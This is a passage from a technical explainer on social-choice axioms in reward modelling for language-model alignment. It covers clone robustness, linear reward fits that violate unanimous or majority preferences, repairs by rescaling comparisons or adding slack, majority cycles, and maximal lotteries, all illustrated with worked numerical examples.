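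$$|r'(y)-r'(y')|\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad|r'(z)-r(z)|\le\delta$$

for every response z already present. In other words, a close enough copy gets nearly the same score as the original and leaves all the existing scores nearly unchanged. This asks more than the corresponding axiom for elections, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987 and which protects only the winner. In one respect the new axiom is lenient, since it applies only when the shares in the data match those in the population.

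Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit fails this axiom. They then repair it by giving each response a weight w(y), equal to the fraction of the space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other response in the data. The new loss is

$$-\sum_{y,z}w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y\succ z)\ln\sigma(r(y)-r(z))+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

Their illustration is a unit square with responses at three of its corners. The response at the corner between the other two has a weight of 0.25, and the outer two have 0.375 each. If we add a clone 0.1 away from one of the outer responses, the original and the clone have a combined weight of 0.42, the other outer response has 0.34, and the middle one has 0.24. The clone takes most of its weight from the original and very little from the rest. Annotators also treat the clone and the original alike, so the loss and the scores that minimise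 it hardly change.

The weighted fit still follows a Borda count, but each win now counts in proportion to the opponent's weight. In the food-donation example with preferences evenly divided between a and a′, if the two copies share the weight that a had alone, policy b's two losses to them count as one, and b leads a by the same margin as before the clone appeared.

The repair does not cover the version in which all 100 stakeholders rank a just above a′. Procaccia and colleagues assume that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and that each person's utility changes only slightly between nearby responses, so people choose between clones almost at random. If everyone reliably notices the small difference, a still gains from beating its clone. With the weight shared equally, a overtakes b if more than 60 of the 100 prefer a to a′. The kidney-allocation studies give the assumption some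 support, since people answered less consistently when they valued two patients about equally. The assumption is less likely to hold when clones differ in something that everyone notices, such as a typo.

To test the method on text, Procaccia and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They built one dataset without extra clones and one with them. Adding the clones changed which descriptions the standard fit scored highest on average, from those about romance to those about art. The weighted fit's average scores stayed roughly the same. They designed the datasets to bring out the problem and make no claim about how common it is in real training data. They add that a plain request to describe Paris might not produce answers that separate so neatly by topic.

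The theorem requires many comparisons for every pair, but in the test, as in much real training, each response appeared in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as a single alternative. This gives more comparisons per alternative but requires deciding where one group ends and the next begins.

The weights depend on a similar decision. Halpern and colleagues observe that the guarantee holds only relative to a chosen embedding, distance, and space of possible responses. "Take it with food" and "never take it with food" differ by one word, and an embedding that places them close together would make opposite advice count as near-duplicates. The same advice in English and in Finnish might count as two distinct answers. A response with no near neighbours gets a large weight, even if the system would never produce anything like it.

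In the five-annotator case, the top response can depend on the chosen distance. Suppose the three responses lie on a line from 0 to 1, with a at 0 and c at 1. If the distance puts b at 0.8, close to c, the weights are 0.4 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.1 for c. Since c has less than a fifth of the weight, a comes first. If another distance puts b at 0.2, close to a, the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and b comes first. Developers can at least refit with several embeddings to check whether the top response changes. Procaccia and colleagues did part of this check in the Paris test and got similar results with several choices of the space of possible responses.

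## When a fitted reward contradicts a unanimous preference

The reward model with the lowest total loss can rank response B above response A even though everyone prefers A. Developers need scores for responses that nobody has compared, so the model calculates every score from the same parameters. As a result, a change that corrects one comparison also moves the scores of other responses. If the model could give every response its own score, it would never contradict a unanimous preference, because its ranking would follow Borda's rule, which satisfies unanimity.

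### Scores that share their weights

A typical reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, its features, and combines them into one score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest version, which they call linear social choice. Each alternative c has a known list of features x_c. Each stakeholder ranks the alternatives by their own weighted sum of these features, as in virtual democracy. The aggregation rule takes everyone's rankings and returns a single list of weights θ, which gives each alternative the score

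$$r(c)=\theta\cdot x_c$$

A linear reward cannot produce every ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) illustrates this with three alternatives whose single feature has values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them from high to low, and a negative weight ranks them from low to high. The other four orders are impossible, so the middle alternative can never come first. More features allow more rankings. With two features, a linear reward can produce any ranking of three alternatives that do not lie on one line, but not every ranking of four.

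### One person and three responses

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show this failure with only one stakeholder and three alternatives. The features in their example can be read as length and clarity, measured relative to response b. The stakeholder gives length a weight of 0.1 and clarity a weight of 1.

| Response | Length | Clarity | Value to the stakeholder | Fitted score |
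|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | −0.010 |

The only stakeholder ranks a first, c second and b third. If the vector θ must have length one, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at about (1.000, 0.004), a quarter of a degree from (1, 0). The resulting reward ranks b above c, which contradicts the stakeholder's preference.

The comparison between b and c barely affects the fit because the two responses are so close together. It adds between 0.686 and 0.700 to the loss, whichever way the arrow points. The other two comparisons each add about 0.31 if the arrow points along the length axis and about 0.69 if it points along the clarity axis. The best reward has a total loss of 1.32, while any reward that ranks c above b has a total loss of at least 1.49.

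Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on length to a budget. Common comparisons and those between very different responses most influence how the fit uses this budget. Without the limit, the error would disappear. The arrow (100, 1000) points in the same direction as the stakeholder's own weights, ranks all three responses correctly and has a loss close to zero.

### Why disagreement limits the length too

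Developers do not usually fix the length of θ, but disagreement among annotators limits it in much the same way. Suppose two-thirds of annotators prefer response y to response z. The average loss on this pair is 0.64 if y leads by 0.69 points, but 1.67 if y leads by five points, because the loss heavily penalizes such a wide gap for the third who prefer z. If the differences between disputed responses span the feature space, θ cannot grow long in any direction without raising the loss.

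For example, suppose two of three annotators give length a weight of 1 and clarity a weight of 3. The third gives length a weight of −1 and ignores clarity.

| Response | Length | Clarity | Value to each of the two | Value to the third | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.868 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.531 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

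Response d is slightly shorter and slightly clearer than c, and all three annotators prefer it. With every pair compared equally often and no limit on θ, the loss is lowest at θ of about (0.337, 0.195), which ranks c above d. Because the two long responses are also the clear ones, the fit attributes too much of their wins to length, and so it scores d too low for being shorter.

A gap of 0.002 points would hardly affect the system's behaviour, but the same θ also scores responses that no annotator has seen. A response with a length of −2 and a clarity of 1 differs from c in the same direction as d does, but by much more. All three annotators would prefer it to c, yet its score is −0.48. In policy training with β = 10, the difference between its score and c's multiplies the odds in favour of c by about 120.

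Developers can't easily detect the error from the loss, because the best θ that does not rank c above d has a loss only about 0.1 per cent higher than that of the fitted θ.

### The theorem

Ge and colleagues prove that the problem affects a wide family of methods. Let ℓ(t) be the loss from one person's preference on one pair, where t is the score of the response that person likes less minus the score of the one they like more. For the Bradley–Terry model, ℓ(t) = ln(1 + eᵗ). A linear rule that minimises the total loss violates both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency on some profiles if

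- some value of t gives a lower loss than t = 0, and
- ℓ is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex.

A function is convex if its graph never bends downwards. The first condition rules out losses that are minimized by giving every option the same score. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and two common alternatives, the hinge and exponential losses. It assumes that every stakeholder ranks all the options and that every pair counts equally, so missing or uneven data can't be the cause of the contradiction.

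The three-annotator example violates both axioms. The two annotators who agree are a majority, so pairwise majority consistency requires their ranking, which is a, b, d, c. The weights (1, 3) would produce that ranking.

Nasipuri and colleagues note that the published proof contains an incorrect value of θ, which can be corrected without changing the theorem. They do not say which value is wrong, but it is probably the direction (1, 1) given for the majority, which would make the majority rank the two near-copies in the wrong order. A direction with more weight on the second feature, such as the (1, 3) used above, avoids this.

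Ge and colleagues prove that replacing each pair's votes with the majority's answer before fitting yields the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can produce it. But they also prove that every linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair violates unanimity on some profile. Sometimes the majority preferences form a ranking that no linear reward can produce, so the rule has to reverse at least one pair. The rule treats a majority of 51 per cent the same as one of 100 per cent, so the reversed pair may be unanimous. Even the Kemeny rule can violate unanimity when restricted to rankings that a linear reward can produce.

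### More flexible rewards

A more flexible reward can still violate both axioms. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the stakeholders' rewards linear but allow the fitted reward to be a polynomial in the features. They prove that for any fixed degree, there is a profile with two features and three voters on which the fit violates both axioms, provided the loss is strictly convex, differentiable, bounded below and rising at zero. The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions.

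In the construction, two voters care only about the first feature and one cares only about the second. Among most of the alternatives, each gain on the first feature comes with a larger loss on the second. Fitting the majority's preferences therefore produces a reward that rises as the sum of the two features falls. This reward scores one alternative below its neighbour even though it is slightly better on both features. There are so many other alternatives that a polynomial of the given degree cannot curve enough to correct the ranking of this pair. The construction needs eight alternatives for degree two and 112 for degree ten. For a fixed set of alternatives, a polynomial of high enough degree would avoid the problem, because it could give each alternative its own score.

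Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. For every fixed width of at least two, there is a finite bound W such that networks with all their parameters between −W and W violate unanimity on some profile. The proof uses 27 alternatives for width two and 1,683 for width ten. They conjecture that deeper networks and transformers have the same fault when their features are fixed. Developers of large reward models usually train the features too, and neither theorem covers that case.

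Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that better features also expose more of the conflict between annotators. They divide a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The part caused by responses that the features cannot distinguish shrinks as the features improve. The part caused by preferences that no single score can reproduce, such as Condorcet cycles, tends to grow as the model distinguishes more responses. In tests on three datasets of real preferences, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. A reward can always ignore an extra feature, so adding one cannot raise the lowest achievable loss. The higher loss with more features therefore probably reflects how the rewards were fitted.

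### Choosing among the possible rankings

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both axioms, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among the alternatives that come first in at least one of these rankings, it chooses the one with the highest Copeland score. It fills each later place in the same way, keeping the earlier places fixed. The rule also guarantees that an alternative ranked first by a majority wins, and that a winner still wins if someone moves it up in their ranking.

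In the three-annotator example, the rule returns a, b, d, c. It uses only which pairs are unanimous and which side has the majority on every other pair, so developers can apply it without complete rankings, but they need enough labels on each pair to establish unanimity. If 90 per cent of a population prefer one response, five randomly chosen annotators will all prefer it 59 per cent of the time, and the rule will then treat a large majority as unanimous.

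For each position in the ranking, the rule has to test whether each candidate is possible, and every test requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. Ranking 2,000 responses could require solving about two million of them. The rule also assumes that each stakeholder's own ranking could come from a linear reward. If this is false, there may be no possible ranking that respects all the unanimous preferences, in which case the rule returns nothing.

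The gaps between scores are also undetermined. The weights (1, 3) and (1, 300) both produce the ranking a, b, d, c, but a leads c by 5 points with the first and 302 with the second. Policy training depends on these gaps, so developers would have to set them by some other method.

### Changing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and change the data. Each comparison corresponds to an arrow in feature space from one response to the other. They prove that a linear fit respects unanimity if the arrows have equal lengths and cover all directions uniformly, and at least two voters have different directions. The loss must be convex, never decreasing, bounded below, differentiable and rising at zero. The guarantee covers every possible pair of responses, including those nobody has compared.

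The proof relies on symmetry. With uniform data, each voter's loss depends only on the length of θ and the angle between θ and that voter's weights. If θ ranks some pair the opposite way from every voter, we can rotate θ, without changing its length, so that it moves closer to every voter's weights. This lowers every voter's loss, so the original θ was not the best fit.

Uniform directions are not enough if the lengths vary. Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample with two weighted voters in which comparisons are longer in some directions than in others. Developers can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before calculating the loss. This step alone is enough in the one-person example, where the best arrow then points about 47 degrees away from the length axis, just past the 45 degrees at which c overtakes b.

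It also restores the unanimous preference in the three-annotator example, where the fitted weights become about (−0.40, 2.03) and d leads c by 0.014 points. But b now beats a by 0.40 points, although two of the three annotators prefer a. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that pairwise majority consistency can also fail when the directions are uniform.

They doubt that this second failure matters. If 51 per cent of voters share one list of weights and 49 per cent share another, pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to follow the 51 per cent completely. If two per cent of voters change sides, it must switch to the other list. A compromise between the two lists, such as the one produced by averaging per-person models, may be preferable.

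A drawback of rescaling is that a pair of near-copies then influences the fit as much as a pair of very different responses. Making the directions uniform is much harder than making the lengths equal, because language models produce some kinds of difference far more often than others and reward models may use hundreds of features. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for neglected directions, giving more weight to the comparisons that cover them, and collecting new comparisons where necessary. They leave open how many comparisons this would take.

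### Adding slack to each response

Nasipuri and colleagues start from whatever features and comparisons the developers already have. They give every response in the data its own correction ε_c, called slack:

$$r(c)=\theta\cdot x_c+\varepsilon_c$$

The three alternatives with feature values 0, 1 and 2 score 0, 2.001 and 2 if the weight is 1 and the middle one gets a slack of 1.001, so the middle one can now come first. A linear program finds the smallest total slack that lets the preferred response in every unanimous and majority pair outscore the other by at least a margin η. If the majority preferences contain cycles, the method first drops some majority pairs, but never a unanimous one. A solution exists for any set of annotator preferences.

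A new response has no slack, however, so only θ is useful outside the training data, and minimising the slack can give a poor θ. In one of Nasipuri and colleagues' examples, four alternatives have feature values of −3, −2, −1 and 60. The weight that needs the least slack gets four of the six pairs wrong, while a weight with the opposite sign gets only two wrong. Their second program therefore adds a penalty, scaled by λ, for each pair on which θ alone falls short of the margin.

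For m responses with d features, where Δ is the greatest distance between the two responses in any constrained pair, they prove that

$$\text{total slack}\le(\eta+\Delta\sqrt d)\left\lfloor\frac{m^2}{4}\right\rfloor$$

however large λ is. Without the penalty, the bound falls to η⌊m²/4⌋, and some profiles need at least half of that. The total stays below a constant if η shrinks in proportion to 1/m², but this is mostly a matter of units, since a smaller margin calls for smaller corrections.

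Nasipuri and colleagues tested the method on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements to help groups find common ground. Groups of five people had each ranked four statements on a question. The researchers sampled 500 questions, with 2,000 statements in total, and represented each statement by 768 features from a standard language model. They counted the pairs that θ alone ranked the wrong way.

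| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack with penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The reported 16.12 per cent reduction in violations is a difference in percentage points, from 17.51 to 1.39, so about 92 per cent of the violations disappeared. The total slack in the version without a penalty was about 0.002, far below the theoretical limit of 10 for this number of statements and a margin of 0.00001.

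The comparison may make the new method look better than it is. The method uses 768 weights to order only four statements per question, and Nasipuri and colleagues describe no test on questions left out of the fitting. They also required the Bradley–Terry weights to stay between −1 and 1 and stopped that fit after at most 100 steps. Limiting the weights can cause violations, as the one-person example shows. The slack method had the same limit, but it needs only a tiny margin, so the limit affects it much less.

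With fewer features, the slack method reversed more unanimous preferences than Bradley–Terry did. When the features of the 500 questions were compressed to 500 numbers, the slack method reversed 5.07 per cent of unanimous pairs and Bradley–Terry 3.34 per cent. Bradley–Terry also reversed fewer with 150, 200 and 250 features. A likely reason is that the slack method's penalty treats every pair alike, whereas in the Bradley–Terry loss a five-to-nil vote has more influence on the fit than a three-to-two one. The slack method still made fewer errors overall, because it got more of the narrow majorities right. Developers who care mainly about unanimity could give unanimous pairs a larger penalty.

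### How often it happens

One can object that the theorems all concern worst cases. The counterexamples place two responses very close together and arrange the others to distort the fit. Ge and colleagues call their results theoretical and offer them as a way to examine methods, not as evidence that existing systems perform badly. Dai and Fleisig propose a version of unanimity that applies only when everyone's preference exceeds some margin. This version would permit the reversal of c and d in the three-annotator example, but not the reversal of c and the much shorter, clearer response that no annotator saw.

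Dong and colleagues also cite a more reassuring result by Xiao and others, that RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency when a single evaluator labels each comparison. But according to Nasipuri and colleagues, that work places no restriction on the reward. It therefore does not address failures caused by shared parameters.

The deliberation data give the most direct measurement. Based on the percentages in the table, about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, and the ordinary linear fit reversed roughly one in 45 of those. Such reversals were uncommon, but they occurred even though nobody had chosen the statements to produce them. The rate rose to about 15 per cent in a smaller test with only 25 features, so it depends heavily on how much the features capture.

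There appears to be no published count of how often the large reward models used to train language models reverse a unanimous preference. The nearest evidence comes from *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which compares the gaps in reward that these models predict between preferred and rejected responses. The gaps were about as wide on pairs that divided the annotators as on pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, even when the training data included every annotator's label. A wide gap therefore does not indicate that the annotators agreed. But the result does not show whether the models reverse unanimous preferences, because a model could predict too wide a gap on disputed pairs and still rank every unanimous pair correctly.

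To measure how often a fitted reward contradicts a unanimous preference, developers could set aside some pairs with several labels each, fit the reward without them, and count how many of the unanimous pairs it ranks the other way. This requires several labels per pair, where one is normal. The set-aside pairs should also include differences that are rare in the training data, since those have the least influence on the fit.

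### When the voters are written principles

The unanimity axiom seldom applies to a large group of annotators, because they rarely all agree. If each of 100 people independently has a 95 per cent chance of preferring A, all of them prefer it only about 0.6 per cent of the time. A rule could also satisfy the axiom while overriding majorities of 99 to 1.

Hollender and Kraiczy therefore apply the axiom to principles. In training based on a written constitution, each principle can be treated as a voter that prefers whichever response follows it better. With three principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, agreement is common, since all three would agree on one pair of responses in four even if their preferences were independent coin tosses. The axiom is then violated when a response gets a lower reward than another that is less helpful, less honest and less harmless. No weighting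 of the principles could justify that. In the linear model, it can happen with only two weighted principles.

The repairs are also more practical here. A model can judge every pair under every principle, so developers know which pairs are unanimous and can impose those preferences as constraints. Hollender and Kraiczy also think the linear assumption is more realistic for principles than for people, because there is some evidence that language models represent certain high-level concepts as directions in feature space. However, the constraints cannot make up for a missing principle. If no principle covers plagiarism, enforcing unanimity guarantees the higher reward to a plagiarised response that wins on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

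## Handling majority cycles

When majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, no reward model can match every majority preference, however many features it has. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if there is no cycle and no pair is tied, some set of scores ranks all the responses in the majority's order. Fitting a reward model in the usual way may still not produce those scores, as with the five annotators whose Condorcet winner came second.

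### Finding cycles and ruling out sampling error

Checking responses three at a time is enough to detect a majority cycle. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. If c also beats a, then a, b and c form a cycle. If a beats c instead, then a, c and d form one. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

Counting the cycles takes only each response's number of majority wins. In a set of three without a cycle, exactly one response beats both of the others. A response with w wins is in that position in w(w − 1)/2 sets, so for n responses without ties

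$$\text{cyclic sets of three}=\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6}-\sum_i\frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}$$

Each of the food-donation dispatcher's three policies wins one contest, so the formula gives 1 − 0 = 1 cycle. Twenty responses form 1,140 sets of three, but developers need the results of only 190 pairwise contests to count the cycles.

Some observed majority cycles will be accidents of sampling. Among three options, two of the eight possible combinations of pairwise majorities are cycles. If opinion is evenly split on every pair and different people judge each pair, all eight combinations are equally likely, so a cycle appears by chance a quarter of the time.

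A simple safeguard is to accept a cycle only if each of its majorities would be unlikely to arise from an even split. If the population has no cycle, at least one of the three majorities must be an error, so a 5 per cent limit on each keeps the risk of a false cycle at or below 5 per cent. The narrowest majority usually determines whether the cycle passes. Suppose the hundred stakeholders in the dispatcher example were a random sample of a larger public. Sixty of them prefer c to a, and an even split would produce 60 or more only 2.8 per cent of the time, so the cycle passes. A majority of 30 out of 50 would fail, because an even split would produce 30 or more 10 per cent of the time. Anyone who tests all 1,140 sets needs a much stricter limit, since a 5 per cent error rate would mean about 57 false cycles.

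Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, pool the evidence from every set. If all the answers come from one ordering plus independent noise, and most favour i over j and j over k, the share favouring i over k must be at least as large as either of the other two shares. Chawla and colleagues put the items in Borda order, measure the average shortfall from this condition, and compare it with shortfalls in data simulated from a single ordering. A large shortfall rules out a single noisy ordering but does not establish a cycle. For example, if 70 per cent favour i over j, 70 per cent favour j over k and 60 per cent favour i over k, the condition fails, but the majority preferences still rank i first, j second and k third.

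### How often people's preferences form a cycle

Three responses can be ranked in six ways. Liu and colleagues simulated populations in which every mix of these six rankings was equally likely, and about 6 per cent of the populations had a majority cycle.

Longer lists make cycles much more likely. Liu and colleagues first assume that each annotator picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. For at least three annotators and n responses, they prove that

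$$P(\text{at least one cycle})\ge 1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that the theorem leaves unspecified. The case of three annotators shows why the probability climbs. They form a cycle over three given responses one time in 18, because once the first annotator has a ranking, the other two must hold its two rotations. Thirty responses contain ten separate sets of three, each with its own independent chance, so the probability of a cycle is at least 44 per cent. With 300 responses it is at least 99.7 per cent.

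Purely random rankings are unrealistic, so Liu and colleagues also use the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. An annotator builds a ranking by choosing the first response with probability proportional to its weight, then choosing the second the same way from those that remain, and so on. A bound of the same form holds if all the weights lie between two fixed limits, but the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of annotators.

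This result is weaker evidence against reward models than it looks. In the Luce model, an annotator prefers i to j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithms of the weights as scores. If the weights differ, a large enough population of such annotators has no cycles, and one score per response describes its preferences exactly. The cycles in the theorem arise when a fixed panel ranks an ever longer list of responses with similar weights. These cycles are real if the panel is the whole group whose preferences count, but they are sampling error if the panel represents a larger public.

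A cycle among poor responses also does little harm. In one example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 53, 52 and 51 per cent of the vote, so a policy can produce the fourth. They prove that such responses, called Condorcet winners, also become rarer as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, the chance that one exists is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so quadrupling the responses about halves it. The earlier doubt about small panels applies to this result too.

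Evidence from real people is thinner. Liu and colleagues cite a cycle that Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard documented in real-world data in 2001, but a single case can't show how common cycles are. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of orderings to people's answers on the Moral Machine's self-driving car dilemmas. The largest component, with 59 per cent of the comparisons, favoured protecting children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 per cent, favoured lawful and high-status people, and a small third component made up the rest. Divisions like these make cycles possible but not likely. If the 59 per cent always followed their common ordering, they would win every majority contest and there would be no cycle. Most training data for language models can't be used to estimate how often cycles occur either, because it rarely contains all three comparisons among the same three responses.

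### Cycles among metrics and within one model

Cycles also appear when the voters are not people. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats evaluation metrics as voters that rank language models. Its main data come from HELM MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 academic subjects and records speed and output length as well as accuracy. These are the results of three models on formal logic.

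| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched many combinations of metrics for at least one cycle per subject, so this figure is not comparable with the 6 per cent above. The benchmark's 23 models make 1,771 sets of three for every choice of metrics, so a subject can be among the 51 even if cycles are very rare. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics tested, the rankings were single-peaked in every subject, which rules out cycles. Metrics are also easier to deal with than people, because a developer who cares more about accuracy than length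 can give accuracy more votes without wronging anyone.

A single language model can also contradict itself. Chawla and colleagues asked seven models to compare 50 items in pairs, with four wordings of each question and both orders of presentation. In one dilemma, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. For nearly every model on every task, a single ranking with random noise could not explain the answers, even when the researchers held the wording and presentation order fixed.

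Some of these inconsistencies are mistakes. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of American cities, 13.8 per cent of the sets of three that included Denver violated the single-ordering condition, against 5.7 per cent on average. Populations have a correct order, so a cycle in these comparisons reflects error rather than a conflict of values. Developers who use language models in place of human annotators should therefore not treat a cycle in the labels as evidence that the public is divided.

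### Breaking the cycle at its weakest link

The Kemeny rule turns a cycle into a ranking by overruling as few people as possible, counted across all pairwise contests. Each contest can be drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser, weighted by the margin. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose reversal leaves no cycles. Siding with every majority would overrule the fewest people, and each reversed arrow adds its margin to that number, so a Kemeny ranking reverses the feedback arc set with the smallest total margin.

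In the dispatcher example the margins are 30 for a over b, 50 for b over c and 20 for c over a. The rule therefore reverses the last arrow, which gives the ranking a, b, c.

Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. Twenty responses have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings. A program can avoid checking most of them by storing the best order for each of the roughly one million subsets of responses, but 40 responses have about a trillion subsets.

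Real problems can be easier than this suggests. Liu and colleagues prove that any set of responses without ties splits into a sequence of groups, where every member of an earlier group beats every member of a later one. Each group is either a single response or a set joined by a cycle. The time to find the groups grows only with the cube of the number of responses. A Kemeny ranking keeps the groups in the same order, because moving an earlier group ahead of a later one never overrules more people. The program therefore only has to search within each group, so 40 responses are manageable if the largest group has ten.

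This repair makes most sense when there is a true order to recover. If every judgement is independently right with the same probability, above one half, the ranking with the fewest disagreements is also the one under which the answers are most probable. But when the cycle comes from a conflict of values, the 60 people who prefer c to a are not mistaken, and a dispatcher that follows the Kemeny ranking overrules them on every donation.

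### Models that can represent a cycle

Developers can keep the cycle in the fitted model by not giving each response a single score. A general preference model predicts the chance that people prefer one response to another without assuming that responses have an order. The obvious design is to give a language model both responses and ask which is better. The model has to run on every pair, or 4,950 times for 100 responses, and its answer can change when the two responses are swapped.

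Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each response a short list of numbers. In the smallest version, response y has two numbers, y₁ and y₂, and the model predicts

$$P(y\succ z)=\sigma(y_1z_2-y_2z_1)$$

where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve. Swapping y and z reverses the sign inside the brackets, so the two predictions always add up to one. If every response has 1 as its second number, the expression becomes y₁ − z₁ and the model is Bradley–Terry again.

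Two numbers per policy are enough for the dispatcher, such as (1, 0) for a, (0, 0.62) for b and (−1.77, −0.41) for c. The expression is then 0.62 for a against b (65 per cent), 1.10 for b against c (75 per cent) and 0.41 for c against a (60 per cent). Longer lists add more terms of the same kind, and Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough terms the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences. The model processes each response once, so 100 responses take 100 runs.

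The general model was tested on cycles built from a dataset of rated responses, for example by preferring honesty to truthfulness, truthfulness to helpfulness and helpfulness to honesty. It predicted every test comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry models predicted between 50 and 63 per cent correctly. Bradley–Terry models could reach at most 67 per cent, because a single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right.

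Developers who can predict a majority cycle still need a rule for choosing the system's policy, because the policy that wins most often depends on the fixed opponent it is trained against. If the opponent produces a, b and c equally often, the best reply is b, the Borda winner, which wins 53 per cent of the time. If the opponent always produces b, the best reply is a, and if it always produces a, the best reply is c.

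### Deriving the maximal lottery

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should follow a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over the alternatives that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. To test whether a lottery is maximal, it is enough to compare it with each single alternative, since any other distribution is a mixture of those.

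Let the dispatcher follow a, b and c with probabilities p_a, p_b and p_c. Against a, the lottery gains 20 whenever it draws c and loses 30 whenever it draws b. The conditions for not losing to a, b and c are, in order,

$$20p_c-30p_b\ge0,\qquad 30p_a-50p_c\ge0,\qquad 50p_b-20p_a\ge0$$

The first two require p_c to be at least 1.5 times p_b, and p_a to be at least five-thirds of p_c, so p_a is at least 2.5 times p_b. The last requires p_a to be at most 2.5 times p_b. All three conditions must therefore hold exactly, and since the probabilities add up to one, the lottery is 50 per cent a, 20 per cent b and 30 per cent c. The expected margins confirm it:

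| Opponent | Lottery's expected margin |
|---|---|
| Always a | 0.3 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 0 |
| Always b | 0.5 × 30 − 0.3 × 50 = 0 |
| Always c | 0.2 × 50 − 0.5 × 20 = 0 |

Each policy's share is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two. Policy b, which wins under Borda, gets the smallest share because the contest between c and a is the closest. Drawing a random stakeholder's favourite would instead give shares of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, and always following a would beat that mixture by an expected margin of 5.5. For larger problems, linear programming finds the lottery in time polynomial in the number of alternatives.

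The lottery gives all the probability to a Condorcet winner if one exists. Every other alternative has a negative margin against the winner, so a lottery that sometimes draws one of them loses to the winner on average. This limits how far the lottery protects minorities, because it randomizes only when there is a cycle or a tie, however deeply people disagree. If 51 people prefer a to b and 49 prefer b to a, the lottery always picks a.

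It also makes the lottery's probabilities change abruptly near a tie. If nine of the 35 people who rank b, c, a swap their lower two policies, c still beats a by 51 to 49, and a is chosen with 61 per cent probability. If eleven of them swap, a beats c by 51 to 49 and is chosen with certainty.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also say the lottery satisfies a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. The margin between two lotteries depends only on people's preferences over the alternatives in them, but the lottery that the rule selects depends on the full list of alternatives. For example, if the charity withdraws c, policy a's share of the donations rises from half to all.

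Adding an exact clone, by contrast, does not change the other alternatives' shares. If everyone ranks a new policy a′ just below a, a′ gets no share. If people are evenly split over which of the two is better, a and a′ divide a's 50 per cent. Adding the same clones changed the winner under Borda's rule.

Adding a near-copy can still change the lottery's result when some people rank another alternative between the near-copy and the original. Suppose 51 of 100 people prefer a to b, so a gets all the probability. The charity adds a near-copy a′, which 60 people prefer to a, and two people rank b below a but above a′. Then a still beats b 51 to 49, but b beats a′ 51 to 49 and a′ beats a 60 to 40. The lottery now gives b 83 per cent and the two near-copies about 8 per cent each, although nobody has changed their mind about a and b. This requires a nearly tied contest, but near-ties are common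 among similar responses.

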